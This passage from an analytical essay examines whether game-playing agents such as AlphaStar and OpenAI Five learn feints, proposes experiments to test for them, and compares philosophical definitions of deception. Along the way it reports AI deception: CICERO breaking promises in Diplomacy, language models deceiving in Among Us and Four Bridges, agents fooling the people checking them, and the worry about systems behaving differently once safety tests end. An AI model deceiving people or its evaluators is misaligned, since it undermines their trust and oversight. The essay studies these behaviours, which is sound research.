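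They then tested the decoders on 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself, using another 4,000 games to set how high an output had to be to count as a prediction. They report evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. Predictions of the team's own successes were best after about 10,000 versions of the program, while predictions of the enemy's successes kept improving until the end, at 56,000. Later versions also allowed correct predictions further in advance.

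In the first of the two games against OG, for example, the decoders predicted that OpenAI Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later it was about to destroy them. By then the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside OG's base, which OpenAI Five attacked 29 seconds later.

In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. By the time OpenAI Five reached it 27 seconds later, they also predicted an attack on another tower, on the left side of OG's base. After another 36 seconds, one of OG's heroes came to defend that second tower, and the decoders stopped predicting a continued attack. This looks like an abandoned attack. If it had been a feint, the decoders should have predicted a different target before the defender arrived.

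"Plan" may be too strong a word for what the decoders found. If five healthy heroes are walking towards a weak tower, anyone can predict that it will fall, and the network's memory contains much of the information needed for that prediction. Raiman and colleagues did not compare their decoders with ones that receive only the current observations, so their results don't show how much the memory adds to what is visible in the game. They also did not change the memory to see whether the heroes then went somewhere else.

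A system can have a real plan without representing what its opponent believes. For example, OpenAI Five's memory could encode a plan to attack the bottom tower in 40 seconds but nothing about which tower the defenders expect to lose.

The predictions of enemy successes come closer to representing belief, because they concern what the other team will do. But one can often predict a defender's next move from the positions of its heroes. To find a representation of belief, researchers would have to compare situations that differ only in what the defender has seen. For example, every hero might be in the same place in two situations, but a defender's ward has spotted heroes in the top lane in only one of them. If OpenAI Five represented the defenders' beliefs, and had some sign that the ward was there, its memory should differ between the two situations in a way that predicts the defenders' mistake.

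Less is known about AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues tested which parts of its network contributed to its strength but did not decode future targets from its memory.

### Feints that researchers built in

*Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, a paper by Liu and Peng from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, is the most detailed attempt to define feints for learning agents. Their main example is boxing. They divide a punch into reaching out, hitting and pulling back, and make a fake punch by cutting the movement short and running it in reverse. A real punch then starts from the position where the fake one ends.

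Their account of timing would also apply to StarCraft. A fake punch has to be long enough that the opponent has finished defending against it when the real punch lands, but short enough that the real punch lands before the opponent's next one. Similarly, an army that feints at A and attacks B should reach B after the defenders have left for A and before they can return.

Liu and Peng tested feints in a simulated boxing game with 22 kinds of movement, using four standard learning methods. They trained the boxers for 75,000 rounds in one-against-one matches and 150,000 in three-against-three matches. Only one boxer in each match could use feints, and with all four methods that boxer ended up with higher rewards than its opponents. In the larger matches, it also did better than its own teammates.

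This shows that an agent with ready-made feints can learn when to use them, but not that an agent will discover feints by itself. Unlike the other boxers, this one also had a second policy and could try out a combination in an imagined continuation of the match before committing to it. Some of its extra reward may have come from this planning rather than from misleading its opponent. Liu and Peng could have separated the two effects by giving another boxer the same planning ability but only ordinary punches.

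The paper reports no error bars, and its code was not released. Error bars would have been useful because, with one of the methods, the boxer that was later given feints was already doing better before it had them. The paper attributes this to instability in the learning method.

Liu and Peng also run a test under the name AlphaStar, which they describe as a game. They extend it to six players and add feints to a set of 888 existing policies. When agents can feint, the amount players could gain by switching to their best reply falls from about 0.097 to 0.049. However, Liu and Peng calculate this with their own reward formula, which gives extra weight to the attack after a feint. They did not examine DeepMind's matches against people, so the test is not evidence that AlphaStar feinted in those matches.

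Liu and Peng argue that existing learning methods cannot model feints effectively, because feints need active planning. If they are right, AlphaStar would have been unlikely to invent one. But Liu and Peng did not check whether their ordinary boxers had learned any feints, and the hypothetical example above requires only a habit that happens to win, not planning.

### What newer studies measure

*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) has since reported feints in another game with a fog of war, Generals.io, a browser game in which players move armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base. The paper's agent first learned to imitate human play from 16,320 games, then trained against the three most recent earlier versions of itself. It played 4,700 games against people and ranked in the top 25 on the one-against-one leaderboard.

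Straka and Schmid list "Feints and Sidesteps" among the behaviours that emerged in self-play. When two armies approach each other, or one chases the other, the agent makes unexpected moves to confuse its opponent. Straka and Schmid write that even the top players do not move like this, which is evidence against the agent simply copying human play. They cite four replays.

This is better evidence than anyone has offered for AlphaStar, because readers can look up particular games. But Straka and Schmid do not count the moves or measure how opponents responded, and a sidestep may be merely unpredictable. They kept a version of the agent that had only imitated people, so they could have compared how often each version made these moves.

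Straka and Schmid's training may have been unusually favourable to feints. Their agents played against past versions that always chose their most probable action, because against more random opponents, new agents had learned to exploit random mistakes. An opponent that always responds the same way to a given situation is easier to mislead, since a feint that works on it once will work again.

Misleading behaviour can emerge in simple machines too. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) recounts a 2007 experiment by Floreano and colleagues, in which teams of robots competing for food came to mislead their competitors without being designed to. It also describes a direct measure of deception from Masters and Sardina, the difference between the agent's beliefs and an observer's. This measure would suit feints well, but nobody records the observer's beliefs in StarCraft.

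Deception is easier to detect in studies of language models, because the models talk and vote. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies them playing *Among Us*, a game about finding hidden impostors, and treats deception as an action that shifts other players' beliefs and votes. A vote shows whom a player suspects much more clearly than an army's position shows where a defender expects an attack.

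*Four Bridges* (2026) goes further by changing what the players know. Four agents spread over four rooms. One room is deadly, and the others contain food that is worth more if nobody shares it. One agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or keep quiet. Nobody tells it to deceive. When the researchers told every agent that one of them knew which room was deadly, deception fell sharply in six of the eight language models they tested. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model.

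The method would work for feints, even though keeping quiet is often concealment rather than misdirection and language models learn their behaviour differently from AlphaStar. If an agent makes a move to influence what others believe, changing what they can know should change how often it makes that move.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program, to find proposals that are likely to be deceptive, on the basis that successful deception benefits one player at the other's expense. Researchers could use AlphaStar's value function similarly, by estimating the defender's chances with its army at A and with its army still at B. The difference would show how much the move hurt the defender's chances, though a harmful move may also be an honest mistake.

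### How to test for a feint

The simplest test is to count detachments and the defender's responses to them. Researchers would decide what counts as a detachment before watching any replays, then record every one, including those the defender ignored. The person judging whether the defender responded should not know where the next attack came. Researchers would also need to examine comparable moments without a detachment, because a defender who moves one army after another may already be losing.

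DeepMind's replays allow a modest version of this test. The final AlphaStar and the version that only imitated people each played 90 games. That would probably be enough to show a rise in apparent feints from 10 per cent of the imitation-only version's games to 25 per cent of the final version's, but a rise from 10 to 15 per cent could easily be chance. The final version also faced stronger opponents, who might have given it more or fewer opportunities to feint.

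A real feint may not raise win rates in late self-play. Among fully trained agents, the probability *p* that an opponent responds to a feint may have settled near 0.25, and feints would then win no more games than direct attacks. The same feint could still work very well against people, who respond more often. Researchers should therefore compare win rates at several stages of training and in games against humans.

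Another useful test is whether detachments go where the defender will notice them. A feint has to be seen to work, whereas a real attack usually benefits from staying hidden. Soldiers near an enemy base are visible whatever their purpose, so the best comparison is between exposed and hidden routes of similar length. If detachments take the exposed route and main armies take the hidden one, scouting and random movement become less likely explanations.

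AlphaStar would have had to learn indirectly which places its opponent could see, because its inputs marked the places it could see, not the ones its opponent could. Straka and Schmid's agent receives a map of the places its opponent is known to have seen, so researchers could check whether changing that map alone changes where the agent sends its soldiers.

A stronger test is to hide the detachment from the opponent. Researchers could start many games from the same saved position and remove the detachment from the defender's observations in half of them. The difference in how often the defender moves to A would show how much seeing the detachment affects that move. The researchers would need to control the defender's inputs, for example by using another copy of the agent as the defender.

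They could then continue training with detachments hidden in every game. The hidden soldiers would have to become visible once they started fighting, or the agent might learn to use them for ambushes. In the invented example, *p* falls to the rate at which defenders would have gone to A anyway. If that is close to zero, sending a detachment wins only about 46 per cent of games, and training should make it rare. If detachments remain common, they probably serve another purpose.

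For AlphaStar, researchers should run this experiment both with and without the training pressure to play like humans. A copied feint that no longer works might disappear only when that pressure is removed.

The last test compares the target encoded in the network's memory with the one its heroes appear to be attacking. If OpenAI Five's heroes approach the top tower while its memory indicates the bottom tower, and the team then attacks the bottom tower, the approach to the top was probably not an abandoned attack. In self-play, OpenAI Five also controls the defenders, so researchers could read from their memory which tower they predict will fall. The best evidence for misdirection would be a defending network that starts to predict an attack at the top just after its team sees the heroes there, while the attacking network's memory has indicated the bottom all along.

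The explanations predict different results, although some of the differences are only tendencies.

| Explanation | Route of the detachment | After retraining with it hidden | Target in the network as it sets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feint learned because it wins | Exposed | Becomes rare | The place of the later attack |
| Feint copied from people | Probably exposed | May survive while the pull towards human play continues | Either place, or none |
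| Abandoned attack | Often hidden | Remains, perhaps more common | The place on display, until defenders arrive |
| Scouting | Wherever it can see most | Remains | No attack there yet |
| Random exploration | No preference | Remains occasional | No stable target |

Retraining AlphaStar or OpenAI Five would take a lot of computing. AlphaStar's league trained for 44 days, and OpenAI needed two months to train a second agent from scratch. Continuing to train an existing agent, as OpenAI did more than twenty times when it changed the game or the network, might take less. But DeepMind's data statement for the *Nature* paper lists replays, pseudocode and a description of the network but no trained agents, so outsiders would have to rely on the replays.

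Generals.io is a more practical place to start. Straka and Schmid trained their best agent in 36 hours on a single graphics processor and have published their code. A small team could train it several times with and without visible detachments. The results would show whether a reward for winning is enough to produce feints in a game with fog of war, though they would not show what AlphaStar did in 2018.

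## Whether a learned feint counts as deception

Suppose an agent learned to feint by sending a detachment to base A before attacking base B. Training reinforced this habit because the agent won more often when defenders moved to A. Nobody programmed the move, and nobody has looked inside the network for a plan. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the agent deceives its opponents, because they define deception differently.

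Two other cases are useful for comparison. In an *abandoned attack*, an army marches on A intending to attack, meets the defenders and withdraws into the fog. The defender expects it to come back and stays at A, and the army attacks B instead. With a *random target*, the attacker tosses a coin out of the defender's sight to choose between A and B, and the defender has to guess which.

### What each definition requires

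Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than truth. The second condition excludes little in StarCraft, where agents move to win rather than to inform anyone. The detachment therefore qualifies if it regularly makes defenders expect an attack at A. The abandoned attack also leaves the defender with a false belief, but only by coincidence, so it does not qualify. Choosing the target at random causes no false belief, since a defender who thinks A and B equally likely is right.

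Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, set three conditions for a deceptive signal:

- The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
- The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
- What the receiver believes is at odds with what the sender believes, even if it happens to be true.

The detachment easily meets the first two conditions. The third is awkward in a definition meant to avoid assumptions about what goes on inside the sender. AlphaStar's data included the position of its own army, so in a loose sense it "believed" the army was near B while the defender thought it was near A. It is harder to say that AlphaStar believed anything about where it would attack a minute later. An older definition of animal deception by Mitchell, which *Everybody Lies* (2022) quotes, avoids this problem because it requires only that the signal mean something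 untrue to the receiver. We can check this against a replay, which shows where the army was regardless of what the network represented.

The abandoned attack can meet all three of Chen and colleagues' conditions. When the army withdraws, it is heading for B, the defender reasonably stays at A, and the attacker gains. But Chen and colleagues also distinguish a learned strategy from a lucky error. A strategic signal becomes more likely the more it helps the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled experiments show that it works by changing the receiver's belief. A single abandoned attack isn't enough to show this pattern. An agent would be feinting if it had learned to march on A and withdraw *because* defenders tend to stay there, and its behavior would then show the pattern.

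Their survey is less consistent about feints. It describes them as needing strategic foresight and a deep understanding of the opponent's psychology, but the three conditions require neither.

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to have intentions and beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the philosopher James Mahon gives it as intentionally causing someone "to have a false belief that is known or believed to be false". Deceivers do not have to say anything. One of Mahon's examples, from Kant, is a person who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. Sending soldiers to A is a similar act.

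On this definition, the abandoned attack is not deception, because the attacker did not march on A to give a false impression. Many philosophers would say that the attacker misled the defender without deceiving them. Whether the detachment counts as deception depends on whether the agent intends or believes anything. Thomas Carson proposed a weaker definition, in which the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the falsehood is true. An agent with no beliefs on the matter meets that condition, so intention is the main remaining obstacle to calling the detachment deception.

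Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan define deception more broadly, to include unintentional deception and keeping someone from learning the truth. On their broadest version, the abandoned attack and the secret coin toss could both be deception, and so could leaving an army unseen in the fog of war, which would make nearly all of StarCraft deceptive. Mahon gives a good reason to resist this definition: not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from falsely believing it is Riga.

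### Defining intention by behaviour

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, keep the requirement of intention but define it so that an observer can test for it. Under the definitions they take from earlier work by Ward and others, one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not share that belief.

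Belief and intention are both defined here by behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. It intends to cause a decision if another policy would serve it at least as well were that decision guaranteed anyway.

Their main example is a small war game. A player is strong in 90 per cent of games and weak in the rest, and chooses to defend or retreat. The opponent sees the choice but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only a weak player. The player scores 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. If the opponent attacks only players who retreat, a weak player scores 1 by retreating and 2 by defending. A weak player therefore always defends, and the opponent does best not to attack defenders.

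Sahbane and colleagues count the weak player's bluff as deception because the opponent acts as if it had seen a strong player, and the weak player would retreat if it were sure the opponent would leave it alone. Yet an opponent who knows the odds is 90 per cent sure that the player is strong both before and after seeing it defend. The bluff hides the player's weakness without making the opponent more confident in the false belief that the player is strong. It resembles the decoy that an attacker sends in every game, which a well-informed defender learns to ignore.

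Under the behavioural test, a sensible bet therefore counts as a belief. A defender who guesses A in the coin-toss case acts as though the attack were coming there, so by this test the defender has a false belief half the time. The definition still excludes the coin toss, but the reason is now that the attacker's hidden choice does not influence where the defender goes.

The table applies the definitions to the three cases. "Unknown" marks what nobody has established about AlphaStar or OpenAI Five.

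| Definition | Reinforced detachment | Abandoned attack | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Met, if defenders regularly misread it | Fails: coincidence | Fails: no false belief |
| Chen and colleagues | Gain and rational response met; sender's belief unknown | Can meet the conditions, but shows no learned pattern | Fails: no signal |
| Traditional | False belief met; intention unknown | Fails: no intention to mislead | Fails: no false belief |
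| Sahbane and colleagues | False belief met; intention unknown until someone tests for it | Fails: the attacker wanted the defenders to stay away | Fails: no influence on the defender |

All four definitions can exclude the coin toss and the one-off abandoned attack. They differ on whether the detachment counts as deception, mainly because they set different conditions for the agent that sent it.

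### The case for doing without intention

The best argument against requiring intention for deception comes from animals. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. Biologists call this deception, although fireflies surely don't form intentions about what males believe. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, point out that a definition requiring intention excludes the firefly, while one requiring only a false belief counts every honest mistake as deception.

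Their solution is to ask what the behaviour is for. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. The firefly's false flash exists because it misleads males, so misleading them is its function. Training does for an agent what natural selection does for animals. If the detachment became common because defenders misread it, then its function is to mislead, even if the agent has no idea what defenders think. The abandoned attack didn't become common for that reason, so misleading defenders isn't its function.

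Functional accounts can also measure how misleading a move is. Artiga and Paternotte describe a formula from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which the information that a message *m* gives about a state of the world *q* is

log₂ (P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*)).

A message carries misinformation if it makes something false more probable. In the earlier calculation, the army was near A in 60 per cent of games, and the attacker showed a decoy at A in half of the others. When the army is at B and the defender sees the decoy, the probability of A, given what the defender has seen, rises from 0.6 to 0.75. That is log₂ (0.75 / 0.6), or about 0.32 bits of information in favour of the wrong base. If the attacker shows a decoy whenever the army is at B, the probability stays at 0.6 and the sighting carries 0 bits.

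Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, finds that functional accounts wrongly count some signalling between perfectly cooperating partners as deception. That is a problem for a general theory, but not for this case, since two StarCraft opponents are not cooperating.

Another dispute concerns the word "signal". The philosopher Krstić argues that some deceivers send no signal, so theories based on signals miss them. Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by counting actions as signals. *Deception as mimicry* (2023) instead treats deception as a kind of mimicry. Described this way, a feint by a detachment works because the detachment looks like the front of the main army.

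### The limping plover

The piping plover, a shorebird that nests on the ground, is a harder case than the firefly. When a predator comes near its nest, the plover limps as if injured, and the predator follows it away. This is very close to a feint, because the predator goes to the wrong place and the nest is safer.

A functionalist can call this deception without knowing anything about the plover's mind, because predators misread the limp and that misreading explains why plovers limp. A critic can accept this and still think something is missing. If the limp is a reflex that an approaching animal sets off, the plover can exploit the predator's reaction without representing its beliefs or even registering that it has been fooled.

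AlphaStar's network might likewise have linked a certain arrangement of armies to the order "send ten soldiers to A" without representing what the defender would think on seeing the soldiers. Calling this a trick, though natural, would wrongly imply that the network had represented the defender's thoughts.

Park and colleagues reply to this kind of objection in an appendix, arguing that today's AI systems may well have beliefs and goals. Many philosophers hold that a state counts as a belief or desire because of the role it plays, whatever the brain or machine is made of. On one such view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If an agent sends detachments where defenders will see them, and stops when defenders no longer react, the goal of drawing defenders away may be the best explanation of what it does. These philosophers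 would take that as evidence that the agent really has the goal.

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, require more than a pattern of behaviour. The agent must also have internal states that can be true or false and that cause it to act. Park and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether scientists will need such states to explain what AI systems do. Nobody has looked for them in AlphaStar, so representationalists have no reason yet to think it intends to mislead.

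### Testing for an intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to make this dispute more precise. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have wanted to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

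In the invented example from the last section, the agent won 50 per cent of games when it sent no detachment, 46 per cent when it sent one and the defenders ignored it, and 62 per cent when the defenders moved to A. If the defenders were certain to go to A anyway, the agent could keep its whole force together and win at least 62 per cent of games without a detachment. By this definition, then, it sends the detachment in order to move the defenders. The soldiers' deaths are a side effect, because guaranteeing them would not make sending nobody any better.

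Getting an opponent to move its army is different from causing it to hold a false belief. Ward and colleagues partly close this gap by treating the necessary steps towards an intended outcome as intended too. For example, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. On this account, if defenders go to A only because they expect an attack there, an agent that intends to draw them to A also intends to create that expectation.

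But Ward and colleagues give two versions of their definition, which can lead to different conclusions about this step. One depends on the agent's own picture of the world. In another of their examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The most exact form of the critic's position is that, similarly, an agent whose picture of the world contains the defending army but not the defender's expectations could intend to move the army without intending to deceive anyone.

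The other version uses only behaviour, so an observer can apply it to a real agent. Ward and colleagues try it on agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so the goal of getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places changed course to get the coin.

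A similar test for a feint would put the defenders at A before the agent decides whether to send a detachment there. If the agent still sends one, it is probably acting out of habit. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because a feinting agent would no longer need the detachment, but an agent trying to capture A would also stay away once A was well defended.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural version may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and they describe a case where it seems to give the wrong result. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives. GPT-4 more likely refused because the extra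 sentence made the request look dangerous.

The result also depends on whether the test allows the agent to train again. Suppose the trained AlphaStar kept sending detachments even when the defenders had already left B, but stopped after a few more weeks of training in which detachments no longer drew anyone away. The habit's function would have been to draw defenders away, but nothing in the agent that played the match would have been aiming at that. Park and colleagues could reasonably call this deception, while the traditional definition would exclude it.

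### A ruse that the rules allow

Some people would also object to the word "deception" because it suggests a breach of trust. StarCraft players know that feints are allowed and do not trust each other to show where they will attack, so a player who feints does nothing wrong.

Carson's account of lying supports part of this objection. He holds that liars invite others to rely on what they say and then betray that trust. He imagines two cynical negotiators who routinely misstate their highest or lowest price, each knowing that the other does it too. When one says "that is the highest I can go", Carson does not count it as a lie, because in that setting the speaker is not vouching for its truth.

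This argument is about lying, however, and a feint is not a statement. None of the definitions of deception that Mahon discusses has an exception for conduct that the victim agreed to. Permission affects whether anyone deserves blame, but it does not change what the defender believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also distinguishes what deception is from when it is wrong, and covers only the first. Few people think the Allies wronged the German high command by inventing an army near Dover in 1944, but the high command was still deceived about Calais.

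A better version of the objection is that permission changes what players expect. The two negotiators may not fool each other, because neither takes the other's price seriously. Likewise, a decoy could not mislead StarCraft players who expected one in every game. But players who know that feints are allowed may not know whether a particular move is one, and in the earlier calculation decoys still misled a defender who knew how often to expect them.

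A feint in *StarCraft* differs from the lies of CICERO, Meta's *Diplomacy* program, because it involves no promise. CICERO promised to defend England after agreeing with Germany to attack it. *Diplomacy* players expect betrayals too, but CICERO's trick depended on England trusting its word.

### What a feint implies about AI risk

A confirmed feint would show that a reward for winning can be enough to teach an agent to mislead people, provided the agent had not copied the feint from human games. This would support one part of Park and colleagues' worry about AI systems that behave well during safety tests and differently afterwards.

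Counting a learned feint as deception would not show that the agent had aims outside the game. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its choices can affect that outcome and the outcome can affect its score. The defender's expectations in StarCraft meet both conditions, but the opinions of DeepMind's staff do not, because they had no effect on AlphaStar's reward, which came from the game. A feint is therefore no reason to think that AlphaStar was trying to mislead its developers or knew that anyone was testing it.

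Even someone who doubts that a learned feint is deception has some reason for concern, because Ofria's digital organisms and the simulated robot hand both fooled the people checking them without knowing that anyone was checking. A feint in a game gives developers a reason to look for the same problem wherever a system's reward depends on what a person believes.

Whether the agent intends to mislead still matters for predicting what it will do next. If it has only learned a habit of sending soldiers to A, it may have no other feint to use once defenders learn to ignore that one, at least until it trains again. An agent that represents what its opponents believe could look for another way to fool them, perhaps in a situation it has never met. The two agents might play identically in training, much as the CoinRun agent seemed to be pursuing the coin until someone moved it. A successful feint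 is therefore not enough evidence that an AI system can deceive flexibly.

Removing the incentive to deceive is not simple. In their war game, Sahbane and colleagues either trained the player as if its choice could not influence the opponent or checked each new policy for deception before adopting it. Both methods produced an honest player. The researchers then tried both in a game where one agent reports a number to another and can score only by influencing the other's guess. The first method left the agent with nothing to learn from, but with the second it learned to report honestly.

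An agent that had to ignore its influence on opponents would also play StarCraft badly, because even an honest attack works partly by forcing the defender to respond. Checking for deception is more promising, but Sahbane and colleagues' check goes through every possible situation in a game that lasts a single step. StarCraft has far too many situations for that, and the check would also need a safe policy to start from.
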